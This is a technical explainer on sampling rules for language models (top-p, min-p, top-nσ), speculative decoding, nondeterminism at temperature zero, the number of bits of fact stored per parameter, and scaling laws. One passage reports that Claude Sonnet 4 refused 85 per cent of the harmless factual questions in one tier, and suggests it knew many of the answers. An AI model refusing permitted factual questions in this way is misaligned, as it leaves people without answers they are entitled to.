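| Temperature 2, then top-p with $p = 0.85$ | 50.6 | 30.7 | 18.6 | 0 |

Top-k keeps the same number of tokens at every step, whether one token has nearly all the probability or many tokens share it. With top-p, the number depends on how the probability is spread. It might keep a single token after "The capital of France is" and hundreds in the middle of a story.

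The last two rows use the same settings in a different order. When top-p comes first, "the" and "New" together have 90 per cent, which is enough to reach the 85 per cent threshold. When temperature comes first, they have only 76 per cent, so top-p has to include "London" as well. Aboulalaâ gives temperature first as the usual order, but llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models, truncates first by default. The same settings can therefore produce different text in different programs.

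Min-p also depends on the order. If temperature is applied first, min-p keeps a token if its logit is within $T \log(1/m)$ of the highest one. With $m = 0.1$, that distance is 2.3 at temperature 1, which excludes "Bath", and 4.6 at temperature 2, which includes it.

Some newer rules avoid this by working on the logits directly. Top-nσ keeps the tokens whose logits lie within $n$ standard deviations of the highest. In the example the standard deviation is about 1.5, so with $n = 1$ it keeps "the" and "New" at any temperature, because heating shrinks the gaps and the standard deviation equally. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, proposed sorting the logits and cutting where the drop to the next one is steepest, with drops near the top of the list counting more:

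$$w_i = \frac{l_i - l_{i+1}}{l_1 - l_{|V|}} \cdot \frac{1}{i} .$$

Here $l_i$ is the $i$-th highest logit and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. In the example, the three drops have scores of 0.25, 0.125 and 0.17, so the rule keeps only the first token and the model always outputs "the". When the top logits are evenly spaced, as they are here, the rule gives the same result as greedy choice.

The case for truncation gets stronger as the text gets longer. Aboulalaâ supposes that unsuitable tokens have a combined probability of 3 per cent at each step. The chance of avoiding them for 500 tokens is then $0.97^{500}$, or about one in four million. A text of that length would contain 15 of them on average. Cutting their combined probability to 0.3 per cent would still leave a 78 per cent chance of drawing at least one.

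Truncation can also remove the right answer. In the earlier question about the Volvo B58 bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "Volvo" less than a tenth of the probability it gave "BMW". If each name is one token, min-p with $m = 0.1$ would exclude "Volvo", while plain sampling would produce it about once in 80 attempts. Finlayson and colleagues tried to make truncation more precise by replacing the threshold with a rule that uses the structure of the unembedding to prove that certain tokens are possible continuations. In pilot experiments, their rule did better than threshold rules at open-ended writing, but only with settings close to greedy choice.

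### Why the most probable text is often a poor one

Greedy choice picks the most probable token at each step, but the resulting text isn't always the most probable. Suppose that after "She moved to", the probability of "the" is 66 per cent and that of "New" is 24 per cent. If the most likely word after "the" is "city", at 30 per cent, and "York" follows "New" 95 per cent of the time, then "the city" has a probability of $0.66 \times 0.30$, or about 20 per cent, and "New York" has $0.24 \times 0.95$, or about 23 per cent. Greedy choice still produces "the city", because it picks "the" first and can't change it later.

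Beam search looks further ahead by keeping a fixed number of partial texts. At each step, it extends each one by every possible token and keeps the most probable results. With a width of 2, it would keep both "the" and "New" after the first step and find "New York" at the second. It can still miss the most probable text if that text begins with a token it didn't keep. Checking every possible text is impractical, since even a vocabulary of four tokens allows about a million texts of length ten.

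Beam search works well when the input largely determines the output, as in translation. For stories and conversation, the text it finds is often bad. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with about 770 million parameters, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with a width of 32 produced a sentence that named a Mexican university over and over. With a width of 64 or more, it ended the text immediately, probably because every further token multiplies the text's probability by a number below one. If the end marker has a probability of 1 per cent, ending immediately is more probable than any 20-token continuation whose tokens average 66 per cent, since $0.66^{20}$ is about 0.02 per cent.

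Holtzman and colleagues also found that each time a phrase was repeated, it became more likely to be repeated again. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including randomly sampled ones. Induction heads, which continue sequences that have already appeared in the text, probably contribute to this. Once a greedy rule starts repeating a phrase in this way, it cannot stop, because the phrase keeps getting more probable.

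The most probable sequence can be untypical. If a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that happens only about once in 38,000 attempts. An ordinary run contains around ten tails. Human writing likewise contains some improbable words, and a text without any looks unnatural.

Plain sampling failed in the opposite direction. For the unicorn prompt, GPT-2 Large produced an incoherent passage about Bolivian cattle and television reporters. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages with each method and compared their perplexity, a measure that is low when the model assigns a text high probability, with that of human text. Beam search and top-k produced text that was too probable, plain sampling produced text that was not probable enough, and top-p came closest to human text. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because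 one can adjust $p$ until the averages match. But top-p also did best on a measure that combined human ratings with a statistical test of diversity.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues introduced min-p in 2024 and claimed it produced better and more varied text than the existing rules, especially at high temperatures. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, ranked the paper 18th among its 2025 submissions and selected it for an oral presentation. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the paper's data and concluded that it didn't support the claims.

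The original study asked people to rate the quality and diversity of texts produced by plain sampling, top-p and min-p at temperatures 1, 2 and 3. Nguyen and colleagues omitted the scores for plain sampling, a third of the data, from their first version. They also pooled all settings into a single statistical test, although they claimed that min-p scored higher in every setting. Some of those settings used top-p with $p = 0.1$, which keeps only the top token whenever its probability is at least 10 per cent, so it is close to greedy choice.

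Schaeffer and colleagues used only the settings meant to produce diverse text and ran a separate test for each of the 12 combinations of rating, temperature and competing rule. Min-p was significantly better at the 5 per cent level in five tests. Twelve independent tests of rules that didn't differ would have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one such result, so the researchers applied a stricter threshold that corrects for the number of tests. Only the quality comparison with plain sampling at temperature 3 passed it.

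This refutes the claim that min-p was consistently better, but it doesn't show that the rules are equally good. Min-p scored higher on average in all 12 comparisons, but usually by too little to rule out chance with 53 raters. Nguyen and colleagues later ran a second human study with different texts and settings. Min-p again had an advantage mainly at high temperatures, where all the rules scored worse than at temperature 1.

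To measure accuracy, Schaeffer and colleagues tested nine small open models, each with and without chat training, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tried 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and six settings for each truncation rule. Trying more settings gives a rule a better chance of a high best score, so they compared the rules' best scores after the same number of randomly chosen settings. Min-p did about as well as the others. With a second prompt format, it scored higher than the others for two of 12 models.

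Comparing best scores lets each rule use the temperature that suits it, which for mathematics is likely to be low. The result therefore shows that min-p offers little to a user who can choose the temperature. It is weaker evidence about whether min-p helps someone who wants a high temperature for variety.

### When truncation improves accuracy

The supporting results for min-p came from temperatures of 1.5 to 3, which are higher than most systems use. According to La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, Meta's settings for Llama 3.1 8B specify 0.6, llama.cpp uses 0.8, and the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs use 1.0. La Rosa tested 13 open chat models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters at temperatures 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The tasks were 50 GSM8K problems and 50 from MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions, with three attempts at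 each. La Rosa also ran ten of the models with greedy choice and with top-k, top-p, min-p and top-nσ.

Without truncation, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro as the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. For the first six, the share of attempts that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, and wrong answers did not increase. In a sample of outputs from Llama 3.1 8B, another language model classified all those that hit the limit as degenerate text at 1.3 and as coherent reasoning cut short at 0.7.

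The benefit of truncation depended on this collapse. In the six more robust models that ran with every rule, the largest gain over plain sampling at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0 was 3.3 points. At 1.3, every truncation rule improved accuracy in the four fragile models tested, and the best rule brought each model back to within six points of its accuracy at 0.7. That figure somewhat overstates the recovery, because La Rosa picked the best rule after seeing the results.

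| Models | Temperature | Largest gain from truncation (points) | Upper confidence bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six robust models | 0.7 and 1.0 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 and 1.0 | 11.2 | 16.8 |
| Three other fragile models | 0.7 and 1.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Three other fragile models | 1.3 | 21.3 | 32.7 |

The study used only 50 questions per task, so a gain of up to 9 points for the robust models remains possible. The main MMLU-Pro questions were all about business, because that subject comes first in the file. La Rosa gave three of the models a second set from all 14 subjects, and Llama 3.1 8B's score again dropped much more than the other two models' scores. The study didn't cover creative writing or models of the size that companies now sell, and it included only a small check of models writing a long chain of thought.

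If 3 per cent of draws at temperature 1 were unsuitable, as in the earlier calculation, and one was enough to ruin an answer, almost every MMLU-Pro answer would fail, because a typical one was about 400 tokens long. Yet 12 of the 13 models kept their accuracy at that temperature. Either chat models give unsuitable tokens far less probability than GPT-2 did, or they recover from most of them. La Rosa found some evidence that training after the initial stage matters. Hermes 3, which another developer trained from the same base model as Llama 3.1 8B, lost 19 points, while the Llama model lost 38.

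At still higher temperatures, the choice of rule matters a great deal. Ding and colleagues found that accuracy with top-k, top-p and min-p fell almost to zero at temperature 10, while top-nσ and their own rule still produced usable reasoning. Top-k failed even though temperature doesn't affect which tokens it keeps, because at temperature 10 those tokens are almost equally likely and the model's original probabilities have little effect on which one is drawn. Nobody needs to run a model at temperature 10, so this is mainly a test of the rules' design.

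### Letting a smaller model draft the tokens

Running a large model once per token is slow. In speculative decoding, a faster model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model can compute its own probabilities at every position at the same time because the drafted tokens are already in its input. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes speculative decoding in its survey of decoding methods.

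The standard way of checking leaves the large model's distribution unchanged. Let $q(x)$ be the draft model's probability for token $x$ and $p(x)$ the large model's, after any temperature and truncation. The program accepts a drafted token with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$. If it rejects the token, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement in proportion to $\max(0, p(x) - q(x))$. The draft model proposes $x$ and the program accepts it with a combined probability of $q(x)\min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = \min(p(x), q(x))$. The total probability of a rejection is the sum of $\max(0, p - q)$ over all tokens, which cancels the rescaling of the replacement draw. The overall probability of $x$ is therefore

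$$\min(p(x), q(x)) + \max(0, p(x) - q(x)) = p(x) .$$

Suppose the large model gives the four tokens in the example their probabilities at temperature 1, and the draft model gives them their probabilities at temperature 2. The draft model proposes "the" 47.4 per cent of the time, and the program always accepts it. The program accepts "New", "London" and "Bath" only often enough for them to come up 24.2, 8.9 and 1.2 per cent of the time. In the remaining 18.3 per cent of cases it rejects the proposed token and replaces it with "the", the only token to which the draft model gave too low a probability. In total "the" comes up 65.7 per cent of the time, which is the probability the large model gave it.

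A poor draft model therefore makes generation slower, since the program rejects more of its tokens, but does not reduce quality. The guarantee depends on this acceptance rule. A program that accepted any draft token that was likely enough under the large model would be faster still, but it would change the distribution.

### Why temperature zero can give different answers

At temperature zero there is no random draw, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. In practice, companies' servers often return different texts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, rejects the common explanation that this happens because the many cores of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. According to the paper, the operations in an ordinary run of a language model don't depend on which core finishes first.

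The cause is rounding combined with traffic. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, which is larger when the server is busier. With a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. With a small one, the program may split a sum between cores to keep them all occupied, then add up the parts. The order of addition therefore depends on how many other people are using the server. The resulting differences in the logits are tiny and usually harmless. They wouldn't change the order of "the" and "New" in the example, which have logits of 4 and 3, but they could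 reverse two tokens that are almost tied.

Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model from 2025, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in a sentence about Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

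When the company replaced the operations with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds, though the company hadn't put much effort into optimising the new version. Speculative decoding can cause similar rounding differences, because checking several tokens together may also change the order of addition.

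### How one token redirects an answer

The Feynman answers diverged because each chosen token becomes part of the text the model processes from then on. The program passes on only the token, without its probability, so the text looks the same whether the token was nearly certain or unlikely. Later positions can still use the activations from which the model computed that probability, but the next prediction has to continue from the chosen token either way.

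Both birthplaces were correct, so that split affected only the wording at first, but a split in a calculation can change the result. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B solve a word problem about the cost of sports equipment. After "So the cleats cost", the model wrote 20 under greedy choice and went on to the right total, 115. When the researchers inserted 30 instead, the model continued the sentence as the subtraction 30 − 20 = 10, which was correct arithmetic but didn't fit the problem, and arrived at 105.

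The researchers measured how much a single draw at a given point in the text could harm the answer. Let $R(x)$ be 1 if greedy continuation from the text $x$ leads to the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The sampling risk is

$$R(x) - \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[R([x, v])\big],$$

where $[x, v]$ is the text with the sampled token $v$ added. If greedy continuation would succeed, and tokens with a combined probability of 20 per cent would lead to a wrong answer, the risk is 0.2.

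Troshin and colleagues took 100 problems that the model solved with greedy choice and examined the points where its most probable next token was a whole number. At some of these points, sampling the token often led to a wrong answer, and the probabilities there tended to be spread over several tokens. But a wide spread can also occur when several wordings are equally good, and truncation rules use only the probabilities, so they can't distinguish this case from uncertainty about a number.

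The activations seem to contain some of the missing information. The team trained a small linear classifier on the residual stream to predict risky positions, then used greedy choice at those positions and sampling elsewhere. At high temperatures this balanced accuracy and variety better than min-p did, but at temperatures up to 0.5 it made little difference. However, they measured the risk only on problems that greedy choice had solved, where a different token could not improve the result. On a problem that greedy choice gets wrong, a less probable token may lead to the right answer.

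## How many facts fit in a given number of parameters

A model's weights are a finite list of numbers, so they can store only a limited number of facts. Researchers measure this capacity in bits per parameter.

### Measuring a fact in bits

Choosing among $n$ equally likely answers takes $\log_2 n$ bits of information. Suppose a model already stores the fact that a museum opened at some point in the past 500 years. If every year is equally likely, the founding year takes $\log_2 500$, or about 9 bits. General knowledge can reduce the number of bits needed. If half of all museums opened in the last 50 years, a year from that period takes only $1 + \log_2 50$, or about 6.6 bits.

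Some facts therefore take more room to store than others. In a 2024 study, Allen-Zhu and Li used the same kind of invented biographies as in their work on fixed and varied wordings. A birth date in these biographies has $12 \times 28 \times 200$ possible values and takes 16 bits, while a birth city is one of 200 and takes 7.6 bits. The city where a person works adds no bits, because it is always the city of the employer's headquarters. One person's attributes, including a pronoun, total 47.6 bits.

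The names take up capacity too. If $N$ people have names from a pool of 160 million, each name takes roughly $\log_2(160{,}000{,}000/N)$ bits, which is 14 bits for 10,000 people but only 4 for 10 million. The number of bits per name falls because, when more of the possible names are in use, knowing that a particular name is in use provides less information.

A model can also know part of a fact. If it narrows a founding year to four equally likely candidates, it has stored about 7 of the 9 bits, but an answer sampled from its probabilities is right only a quarter of the time. Nine million bits could hold a million founding years exactly, or almost 1.3 million narrowed to four candidates each. A capacity in bits therefore doesn't convert directly into a number of facts, even when all the facts are the same kind.

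### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of the GPT-2 type, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. They calculated the stored bits per parameter from the models' average losses (in natural logarithms) on names, $p_1$, and on all of a person's attributes together, $p_2$:

$$R = \frac{N \log_2 \dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N \log_2 \dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P} .$$

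$N_0$ is the number of possible names, $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes, and $P$ is the number of parameters. If the model always gives the right attributes a probability of 1, $p_2$ is zero and each person contributes the full 47.6 bits. If it spreads its probability evenly over all combinations, the attributes contribute no bits.

The result depended on how many times each fact appeared in training, in any wording. The paper calls these appearances exposures. After 1,000 exposures per fact, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best models stored at least 1 bit per parameter. When storing the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, models trained with 1,000 exposures learned almost all of it.

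Models trained on a single fixed biography per person stored nearly as much information, but they can answer almost no questions about those people. The limit on bits therefore applies to the facts a model encodes, and the model may recall far fewer.

The researchers also removed all the feed-forward layers from some models. After 1,000 exposures, these models still stored about 2 bits per remaining parameter. After 100 exposures, they stored less than two thirds as much per parameter as complete models did. Attention and embeddings can evidently store facts without feed-forward layers, but this doesn't show how facts are divided among the parts of a complete model.

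Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced capacity, while rounding them to 4 bits lowered it to 0.7 bits per parameter. A model with 8-bit weights that stores 2 bits of knowledge per parameter reaches a quarter of the theoretical maximum.

### A higher figure from random data

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits, which makes 704 bits per sequence. They measured memorisation by how much a model shortens the description of its training data:

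$$\text{bits memorised} = 704\,n + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(x_i),$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability the model gives to the whole of sequence $i$. If it gives every token in a sequence a probability of one half, describing the sequence takes 64 bits instead of 704, so the model has memorised 640. With more data, the total rose until it reached a plateau, and the height of that plateau was roughly proportional to the number of parameters. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

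Random tokens have no pattern, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. With ordinary text, a model may complete a sum correctly because it saw that sum in training or because it can add. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues compared the trained model with a reference model that had learned from much more text. They counted a passage $x$ as memorised only to the extent that the trained model predicted it better:

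$$\log_2 \frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\, p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} .$$

If the reference model needs 100 bits to describe a passage and the trained model needs 60, the trained model has memorised 40 bits of the passage. If both need 100, it has memorised none.

On web text, small models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. With more data, they memorised less and got better at predicting new text. With the largest datasets, they completed passages from the training data hardly more often than passages outside it. A correct completion can therefore come from general patterns.

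The two studies differ in too many ways to identify one cause for the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits. Morris and colleagues describe the lower figure as an estimate by quantisation, which means rounding the weights, but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the losses of 16-bit models and tested rounding separately. Their models also had to learn the wording of the biographies, which doesn't count towards the 2 bits. The length of training differed too. In the study by Morris and colleagues, a model with 6.9 million parameters could hold about 36,000 random sequences, and on a dataset of that size it would have been trained on each sequence around 57,000 times.

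### What a model with 7 billion parameters could hold

The table multiplies each measurement by 7 billion. The last column assumes that the model stores only founding years, at 9 bits each, and has already learned the names they belong to.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Total capacity (billion bits) | Founding years (billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 7 | 0.8 |
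| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 14 | 1.6 |
| Random tokens | 3.6 | 25 | 2.8 |

These figures extrapolate from much smaller models. Allen-Zhu and Li believe, though they have not measured it, that 14 billion bits would be more than enough for all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. They estimate that these sources total 20.5 billion words, which allows about 0.7 bits per word. Lu and colleagues (2024) were far less optimistic, estimating that memorising the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) cite this estimate in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, but object that Lu's models trained for too few passes over the data to reach their full capacity.

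Models also have much less capacity for rare facts when trained on ordinary text than in these experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for facts with 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. If that held for a model with 7 billion parameters, its capacity for such facts would fall from 7 billion bits to about 350 million. With 1,000 exposures and the same proportion of junk, capacity was only 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no junk. When every useful document began with the same special token, much as a web address identifies a source, the models learned from the data alone which documents were worth memorising, and capacity for facts with 100 exposures fell only by a factor of 2.

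Real models miss facts they seem to have room for. At 2 bits per parameter, Gemma 3 27B could hold 54 billion bits, yet it failed to encode almost a quarter of the Wikipedia facts in WikiProfile. If the estimate for Wikipedia is even roughly right, too few exposures and competition from other text are more likely causes than a shortage of parameters.

### The smallest width that holds a set of facts

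Basareh and colleagues looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a list of random facts perfectly. Each fact linked a subject and one of three relations to an object, and every subject, relation and object was a single token. For each list they searched for the best training settings and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. For $N$ facts, between 45 and 49,920, the minimum width closely followed

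$$d = 2.756 \ln(N + 80.6) - 10.09 .$$

For long lists, doubling the number of facts adds about 1.9 to the width needed. A width of 19 was enough for all 49,920 facts. The researchers conclude that capacity grows exponentially with width, in contrast to earlier findings that it grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

The contrast largely disappears when the embeddings are counted. The longest list had 16,640 subjects, each with its own row in the embedding table, so the table held about 316,000 numbers, compared with 4,617 in the rest of the model. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues calculate 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six longest lists, with signs of levelling off. The facts were mostly stored in the embeddings, as in the construction by Ravfogel and colleagues.

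In another experiment, Basareh and colleagues made the embedding table much smaller by going from 9,216 subjects with one relation to 96 subjects with 96 relations, which kept the number of facts at 9,216. The minimum width rose from 6 to 45. By the same method of counting, the first model stores about 2.2 bits per parameter and the second about 1.8, so moving most of the parameters out of the embeddings lowers the capacity per parameter only slightly.

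Adding layers gave a similar result. At a width of 8, a model with one layer could memorise 730 facts and one with 16 layers could memorise 4,850, so capacity grew more slowly than depth. But both models held about 2 bits per parameter when the parameter count included the embeddings.

These results also make it less likely that longer training alone explains the 3.6 bits on random tokens, since 40,000 exposures didn't raise the capacity for facts much above 2 bits. But Basareh and colleagues required every answer to be right, while Morris and colleagues gave credit for partial memorisation.

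The minimum width also depends on how carefully researchers tune the training. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, it grew roughly as $N^{0.75}$ instead of logarithmically. With full tuning, lists in which some facts followed from others needed narrower models, as expected if a derivable fact takes fewer bits.

Parameter counts can also mislead in theory, if they ignore how many bits each parameter stores. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof that about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters are enough to memorise $N$ facts. But $N$ arbitrary yes-or-no facts contain $N$ bits, so each parameter would have to store about $\sqrt{N}$ bits. For a million facts, that is 1,000 bits per parameter, far more than a 16-bit number can hold. Constructed fact-storing layers come close to the theoretical minimum without such precision, but their parameter counts grow slightly faster than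 the number of facts.

### Testing real models on obscure facts

Nobody knows every fact in a real model's training text, so researchers can't calculate the model's stored bits this way. They can test a sample of facts instead. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li of Pine AI used 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the founding years of obscure institutions. Bojie Li isn't the Li who worked with Allen-Zhu.

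Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 using six "landmark" models, from Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth landmark answers it correctly and the third doesn't. The seventh tier contains the questions that no landmark could answer. After a later check for ambiguous names and wrong answers, 1,311 questions remained.

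Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of the parameter count explained 91 per cent of the variation. On this line, a model with 7 billion parameters answers about 38 per cent of the questions correctly, and one with 70 billion answers about 54 per cent correctly.

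Part of this pattern comes from how the test was built. Li dropped questions that a smaller landmark model got right and a larger one got wrong, which removed about 15 per cent of the candidates. The landmark models also grow about sevenfold per tier on average. If each model answered every question up to its own tier and none beyond it, going from 0.5 billion to a trillion parameters would add four of the seven tiers, or 57 points. That is about 17 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The measured slope is close to that, so it mostly reflects the choice of tiers and is weak evidence of how many more facts a larger model holds.

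The filter doesn't explain why models from 19 developers, most of which played no part in sorting the questions, lie so close to one line. Scores on SimpleQA, a factual test without this filter, also tracked model size closely in the ten open models with published results ($R^2 = 0.90$). The sample is small, but the result supports the view that larger models really do know more rare facts.

### Total parameters and release dates

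Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so they can be used to test whether knowledge depends on total parameters or only on active ones. Among 41 such models, total parameters predicted accuracy better than active parameters, with an $R^2$ of 0.67 compared with 0.41. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity Checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, point out that this comparison exaggerates the difference, because most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters and such a narrow range lowers $R^2$. In the first version of the data, a typical estimate of a model's size was wrong by a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones.

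The controlled experiments of Allen-Zhu and Li are better evidence for the same conclusion. Their models with 32 experts used only 8.8 per cent of their parameters for each token. Ordinary models with the same total number of parameters stored only 1.3 times as much, so the models with experts evidently store facts in all of them.

Li also tested whether newer models have better factual recall than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from $-0.04$ to $0.33$. If factual recall had improved as fast as reported gains in general capability per parameter, the rise would have been about 1.3 points a month. Sturgeon and Chan repeated the analysis on the first version of the data, controlling for developer and model family and excluding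 the open landmark models. They also found no clear improvement.

The interval is consistent with slow progress of up to about 4 points a year, as much as making a model 1.8 times larger would add. Even a lack of progress wouldn't show that models have reached their capacity. In the biography experiments, a model of fixed size could store much more when its training included more exposures and less junk, so developers may not have trained their models to retain more obscure facts.

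Whether a model knows a fact seems to depend on how often its training text states that fact, as the exposure results would predict. For well-known subjects, models gave the right name 73 per cent of the time but the right founding year only 47 per cent. For obscure subjects, the figures were 30 and 26 per cent. Li suggests that texts about a famous bridge keep repeating its name but rarely mention the year it opened. The evidence is only correlational, because nobody counted the mentions in the training text.

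### Estimating the size of closed models

Companies rarely disclose the size of their strongest models, so Li used the line in reverse to estimate size from accuracy. The 90 per cent prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so for a model estimated at a trillion parameters it runs from about 310 billion to 3.2 trillion. Some errors were larger. The method put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion. Only a couple of the open-weight model sizes used to fit the line are above a trillion parameters.

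Refusals make the estimates less reliable, because the test scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 72.6 per cent of the questions correctly, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 answered 51.1 per cent. On the fifth tier, the older model refused 15 per cent of the questions and the newer one 85 per cent. Sonnet 4 may well have stored many of the facts it refused to give, but the test can't show whether it did.

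The first version of the paper estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan found that the paper's code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the text said it didn't, and that 131 questions were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They regard this figure as evidence that the method is unreliable rather than a good estimate of GPT-5.5's size.

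In a public reply, Li wrote that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days and that nobody had reviewed them before publication. He agreed that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper no longer penalises wrong answers and estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

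## Why larger models outperform smaller ones

Larger language models usually predict text better than smaller ones of the same design, and the improvement follows a regular curve. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their average loss with

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

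where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. Later researchers estimated $\alpha$ at about 0.35, which means that a tenfold increase in parameters leaves about 45 per cent of the second term.

This scaling law describes how much a larger model gains, but not why. Larger models also tend to be trained with more data and more computation. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on most tests. Even in a family like Pythia, whose models were all trained on the same text, the larger models used more computation, and they are mostly both wider and deeper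 than the smaller ones.

### Wider vectors and less interference

Widening the residual stream reduces the overlap between features. In a space of $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is the model's width, the squares of a unit vector's inner products with $m$ perpendicular axes add up to 1. If the vector's direction is random, each square is $1/m$ on average, by symmetry. Increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 therefore cuts the average squared overlap between random directions to a quarter.

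Training can't do much better than random directions when features greatly outnumber dimensions. For $\nu$ directions of length 1, the average squared overlap is at least

$$\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)} .$$

For three features in a plane this is 1/4, which three directions 120 degrees apart achieve exactly. As $\nu$ grows, it approaches $1/m$.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, connected this overlap to loss in a toy model. The input $x$ lists the strengths of $n$ features, most of them zero. One matrix $W$ compresses the list to $m$ numbers and then reads the features back out:

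$$h = W^\top x, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\,\|y - x\|^2 .$$

The row $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. If only feature $j$ is active, at strength 1, the readout for another feature $i$ receives $W_i \cdot W_j$ when it should receive zero. The loss includes the square of this error, and that square is proportional to $1/m$ on average. The ReLU and the bias $b$ remove some of the interference, but according to the researchers' analysis, they don't change the rate at which it falls as $m$ grows.

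Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition with a training setting that pulled the feature directions either towards zero or towards length 1. With little superposition, the model represented the most frequent features and ignored the rest, so its loss depended on how often the ignored features occurred. The loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With strong superposition, every feature had a direction, and the loss fell roughly as $1/m$ for several quite different frequency distributions. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-a}$, the exponent with strong superposition was approximately

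$$\max\{1,\; 2(a - 1)\},$$

so the loss fell faster than $1/m$ only when $a$ was above 1.5. Token frequencies in ordinary text have an $a$ close to 1.

The researchers then examined four open model families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps between unembedding vectors fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as $m^{-0.91}$, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent. Hoffmann's models gave a similar result. Their parameter count grew as $m^{2.52}$, so an exponent of 0.35 for parameters corresponds to $2.52 \times 0.35 = 0.88$ for width.

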